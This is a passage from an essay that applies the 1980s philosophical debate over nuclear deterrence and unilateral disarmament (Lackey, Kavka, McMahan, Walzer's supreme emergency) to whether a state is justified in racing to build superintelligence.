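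This argument can also support racing, because slightly lowering the chance of a permanent dictatorship would matter enormously too. Deciding whether to race therefore requires comparing the two dangers, as philosophers did in the 1980s when they argued about whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally.

### The dispute over unilateral disarmament

Douglas Lackey argued in "Missiles and Morals" (Philosophy and Public Affairs, 1982) that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons. He compared the most likely nuclear war if both superpowers kept their weapons with the most likely attack if only the Soviet Union did, and estimated that the war would kill at least 15 times as many people. Judged by lives alone, deterrence is therefore better only if it makes war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack on a disarmed United States, and Lackey didn't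 believe that it did.

His conclusion depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The table applies his ratio to 50 years of deterrence.

| Yearly chance of war under deterrence | Chance over 50 years | Deterrence saves lives only if the chance of a one-sided attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Impossible, since it would have to exceed 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 73% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 7.5% |

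The peaceful record since 1949 is consistent with all three rows. By Lackey's reasoning, someone who accepts the first row should support disarmament, while someone who accepts the third could easily support deterrence.

Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin replied in the same journal in 1983, and Lackey answered them in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Hardin's article contrasted unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament. If a mutual agreement is possible, comparing deterrence only with disarming unilaterally leaves out the best option, and a state that has given up its weapons has less to offer in exchange for its rival's. Hardin didn't reject Lackey's focus on consequences. In *Deterrence and Moral Theory* (1986), he argued that nuclear weapons make outcomes matter more than the nature of the acts, because the worst outcome is so terrible.

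Kavka had already proposed a rule for choices like this one, where people can rank two disasters by severity or likelihood but can't put reliable numbers on either. Under his Disaster Avoidance Principle, they should choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. He thought nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after American disarmament, so he favoured deterrence, even though war would be the worse disaster.

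McMahan found a gap in this argument, which compares only the main danger of each policy. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and disarmament a 12% chance of domination, which fits Kavka's ranking. Deterrence might also carry a 5% chance of domination, if the Soviet Union gained some psychological advantage, and disarmament a 1% chance of war. The total chance of disaster would then be 15% with deterrence and 13% with disarmament, so Kavka's principle would favour disarmament.

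The principle also gives the same answer as treating the two disasters as equally bad. If domination isn't as bad as nuclear war, a country might reasonably accept a higher total chance of disaster in order to make war less likely. How much higher depends on how the two compare:

| Disarming lowers the chance of war by | and raises the chance of domination by | Disarming is better if domination is |
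|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | Less bad than war |
| 10 points | 20 points | Less than half as bad |
| 10 points | 50 points | Less than a fifth as bad |
| 2 points | 50 points | Less than a twenty-fifth as bad |

McMahan thought Soviet domination was far less bad than nuclear war. Most people under Soviet rule found life worth living, and he thought most Westerners would too. Those who would rather die than live under a dictatorship could still make that choice, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live. Most importantly, a war might cause human extinction, and he thought it mattered much more that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet control.

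In the AI debate, some supporters of racing fear a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, which would be much closer to being as bad as extinction than anything the Soviet Union was likely to impose. But McMahan's argument about future generations would still apply if people under such a dictatorship had lives worth living. We can only guess whether they would, since no such government exists, and a different guess can reverse the conclusion.

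Racing also works differently from deterrence. A nuclear arsenal protects its owner as long as nobody uses it, whereas a project to build superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage only if it succeeds, which is also when loss of control becomes possible. So someone could agree with Kavka about keeping nuclear weapons and still oppose a race to superintelligence.

### People who don't get a say

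These calculations count everyone equally, but governments don't. Most people think a government should put its own citizens first, for example by building hospitals at home before it builds them abroad. That doesn't mean it may put foreigners in danger for its citizens' benefit, just as parents who may feed their own children first may not store explosives against a neighbour's wall to frighten off burglars.

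Suppose racing raises the chance that everyone on Earth dies by 1 percentage point, and lowers the chance that a rival conquers the United States by 10 points. Suppose also that life under the rival would be a fifth as bad as death. For 340 million Americans, racing would prevent expected harm equal to 6.8 million deaths and add 3.4 million expected deaths, a net benefit equal to preventing 3.4 million deaths. The other 7.9 billion people would bear 79 million expected deaths and gain nothing. To justify the race, the government would have to count one American as worth about 23 foreigners.

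The best answer to the objection about foreigners is that if the rival would otherwise dominate the whole world, everyone would benefit from preventing it, so racing would do more good than harm for people everywhere. But people in other countries may not agree that they would benefit. McMahan thought that for many of them, a world under Soviet domination might be no worse than the one they had. He asked whether it was really better to be a dissident in Iran under the US-backed Shah than in communist Poland.

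In 1985, by Lackey's count, only a third of the world's people lived in countries with nuclear weapons. He cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that imposing a risk is fair when the people exposed to it impose a similar risk in return, as drivers do on one another. Countries without nuclear weapons couldn't endanger the superpowers in return, and the superpowers were working hard to keep it that way. No one could blame the people of those countries for the conflict, either. Dworkin (1985) points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that even someone who blames all citizens of an aggressor for its leaders' acts must treat citizens of third countries as noncombatants.

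Defenders of deterrence can reply that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. Lackey compares deterrence with one such risk, driving. Drivers killed about 20,000 people a year in the United States, while a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, might kill 200 million people outside the country. Driving would take 10,000 years to kill that many, so deterrence is more dangerous unless the yearly chance of a war causing such a winter is below 0.01%.

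About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If either country lost control of a superintelligence, those people would face the same danger as that country's citizens, without having voted for the government that built it. They might accept some risk in return for medicines or protection, but neither government has asked them.

### Supreme emergency

Winston Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939 to describe Britain's situation. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) to explain when a state may break even the rule against killing civilians. The danger must be both imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. Walzer thought, with some hesitation, that Britain met both conditions when it began bombing German cities and had no other way to strike back. The permission ended once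 Germany was clearly going to lose, according to The Past's *War Classics*.

In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu argues that Walzer was wrong to reserve his idea for deliberate killing, because people who merely foresee that their actions will kill innocents face the same moral problem. Racing doesn't involve killing civilians on purpose, but if Neu is right, a government that knowingly puts millions at risk by racing needs a similar excuse.

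The atomic bomb project came close to meeting Walzer's conditions in 1942. The United States was at war with a regime that was murdering millions, and German scientists might have been ahead. By the end of 1944 the danger of a German bomb had passed, so this justification no longer held. The missile race of 1961 never met the conditions, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles.

An American race to superintelligence would be hard to justify in 2026 on the grounds that China will build it otherwise. The danger might be exceptional enough if a lasting worldwide dictatorship is possible, but there is little evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence, and its models are months behind American ones. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists stricter conditions that no peacetime race could meet, including that the state is the victim of aggression and about to lose the war.

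A supporter of racing could object that waiting until a danger is imminent is useless when the defence takes years to build. If the United States had started the Manhattan Project the week before a German bomb was ready, it would have been too late. This is a good objection, and it suggests asking whether a state still has time to respond, rather than whether an attack is close. But it mainly justifies steps that keep a response possible, such as protecting models from theft and watching the rival closely. A state can take these steps without building the most dangerous systems first.

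*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could also claim a supreme emergency. In a race they surely could. If a possible Chinese lead is an emergency for the United States, then so is an actual American lead for China. Each government could then justify a race that created the danger it feared.

### How much does self-defence allow?

The strongest moral case for racing is that a state must not leave its people defenceless against a worse power. George can sacrifice his own career, but a government is responsible for people who never agreed to be sacrificed, including children. If it knew that a brutal rival was about to gain absolute power over them and failed to prevent this when it could have, they would have good reason to feel betrayed.

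This argument needs limits, because it could justify attacking first. Bertrand Russell urged a hard line against the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1948, before it had the bomb. The scholar Lackey thinks Russell was calling for preventive war. Ray Perkins answers that Russell didn't expect his policy to lead to war, according to Lackey's *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*. The American government considered preventive war in 1948 and 1954 and, in Lackey's view, rejected it mainly for military reasons.

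Ordinary rules of self-defence set some limits. In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) notes that people may not kill an attacker if they could stop him just as well by knocking him down, and that most people think it wrong to kill a bystander to save oneself. A state should therefore use the least dangerous means that will protect its people, and it needs an especially good reason to endanger other countries.

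The least dangerous way for a country to protect itself from a rival's nuclear weapons can be very different from matching them. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, argues that if deterrence works as its supporters believe, about 200 warheads each should keep the United States and Russia at least as safe as their much larger arsenals do. He doesn't call for total disarmament, because either country might rearm during a conflict and a failed attempt to disarm could make a catastrophic war more likely. McMahan's argument also allows a small arsenal meant only to deter nuclear attack. The philosopher James Sterba would have a superpower keep weapons that could survive an attack, but not threaten to use them unless conditions got worse.

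Even a small deterrent raises moral problems. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. He argues that retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people, even though it would also punish the leaders who attacked and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But he thinks forming the intention can be right, provided that it is likely to prevent a vast and unjust harm and the risk of having to retaliate is small. Lackey rejects even a small deterrent because it endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

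Whether a country is justified in racing depends partly on what it needs to deter a rival with better AI. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive even very advanced AI, a nuclear power already has enough to prevent conquest. It might want better defences against hacking and drones, but it wouldn't need to build superintelligence first. If Amodei is right that only comparable AI can protect a country, the duty to defend its people could justify staying close behind the leader. It wouldn't justify trying to leave the rival defenceless, since the rival's government has the same duty to its own people.

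The hardest case is one in which a rival is close to building a superintelligence it can control, and only another superintelligence would provide any protection. Matching the rival might then be justified if the second project endangered people no more than the rival's victory would. A government that cut safety work to catch up could easily fail that test. The government trying to catch up would also need good evidence that the rival was that close.
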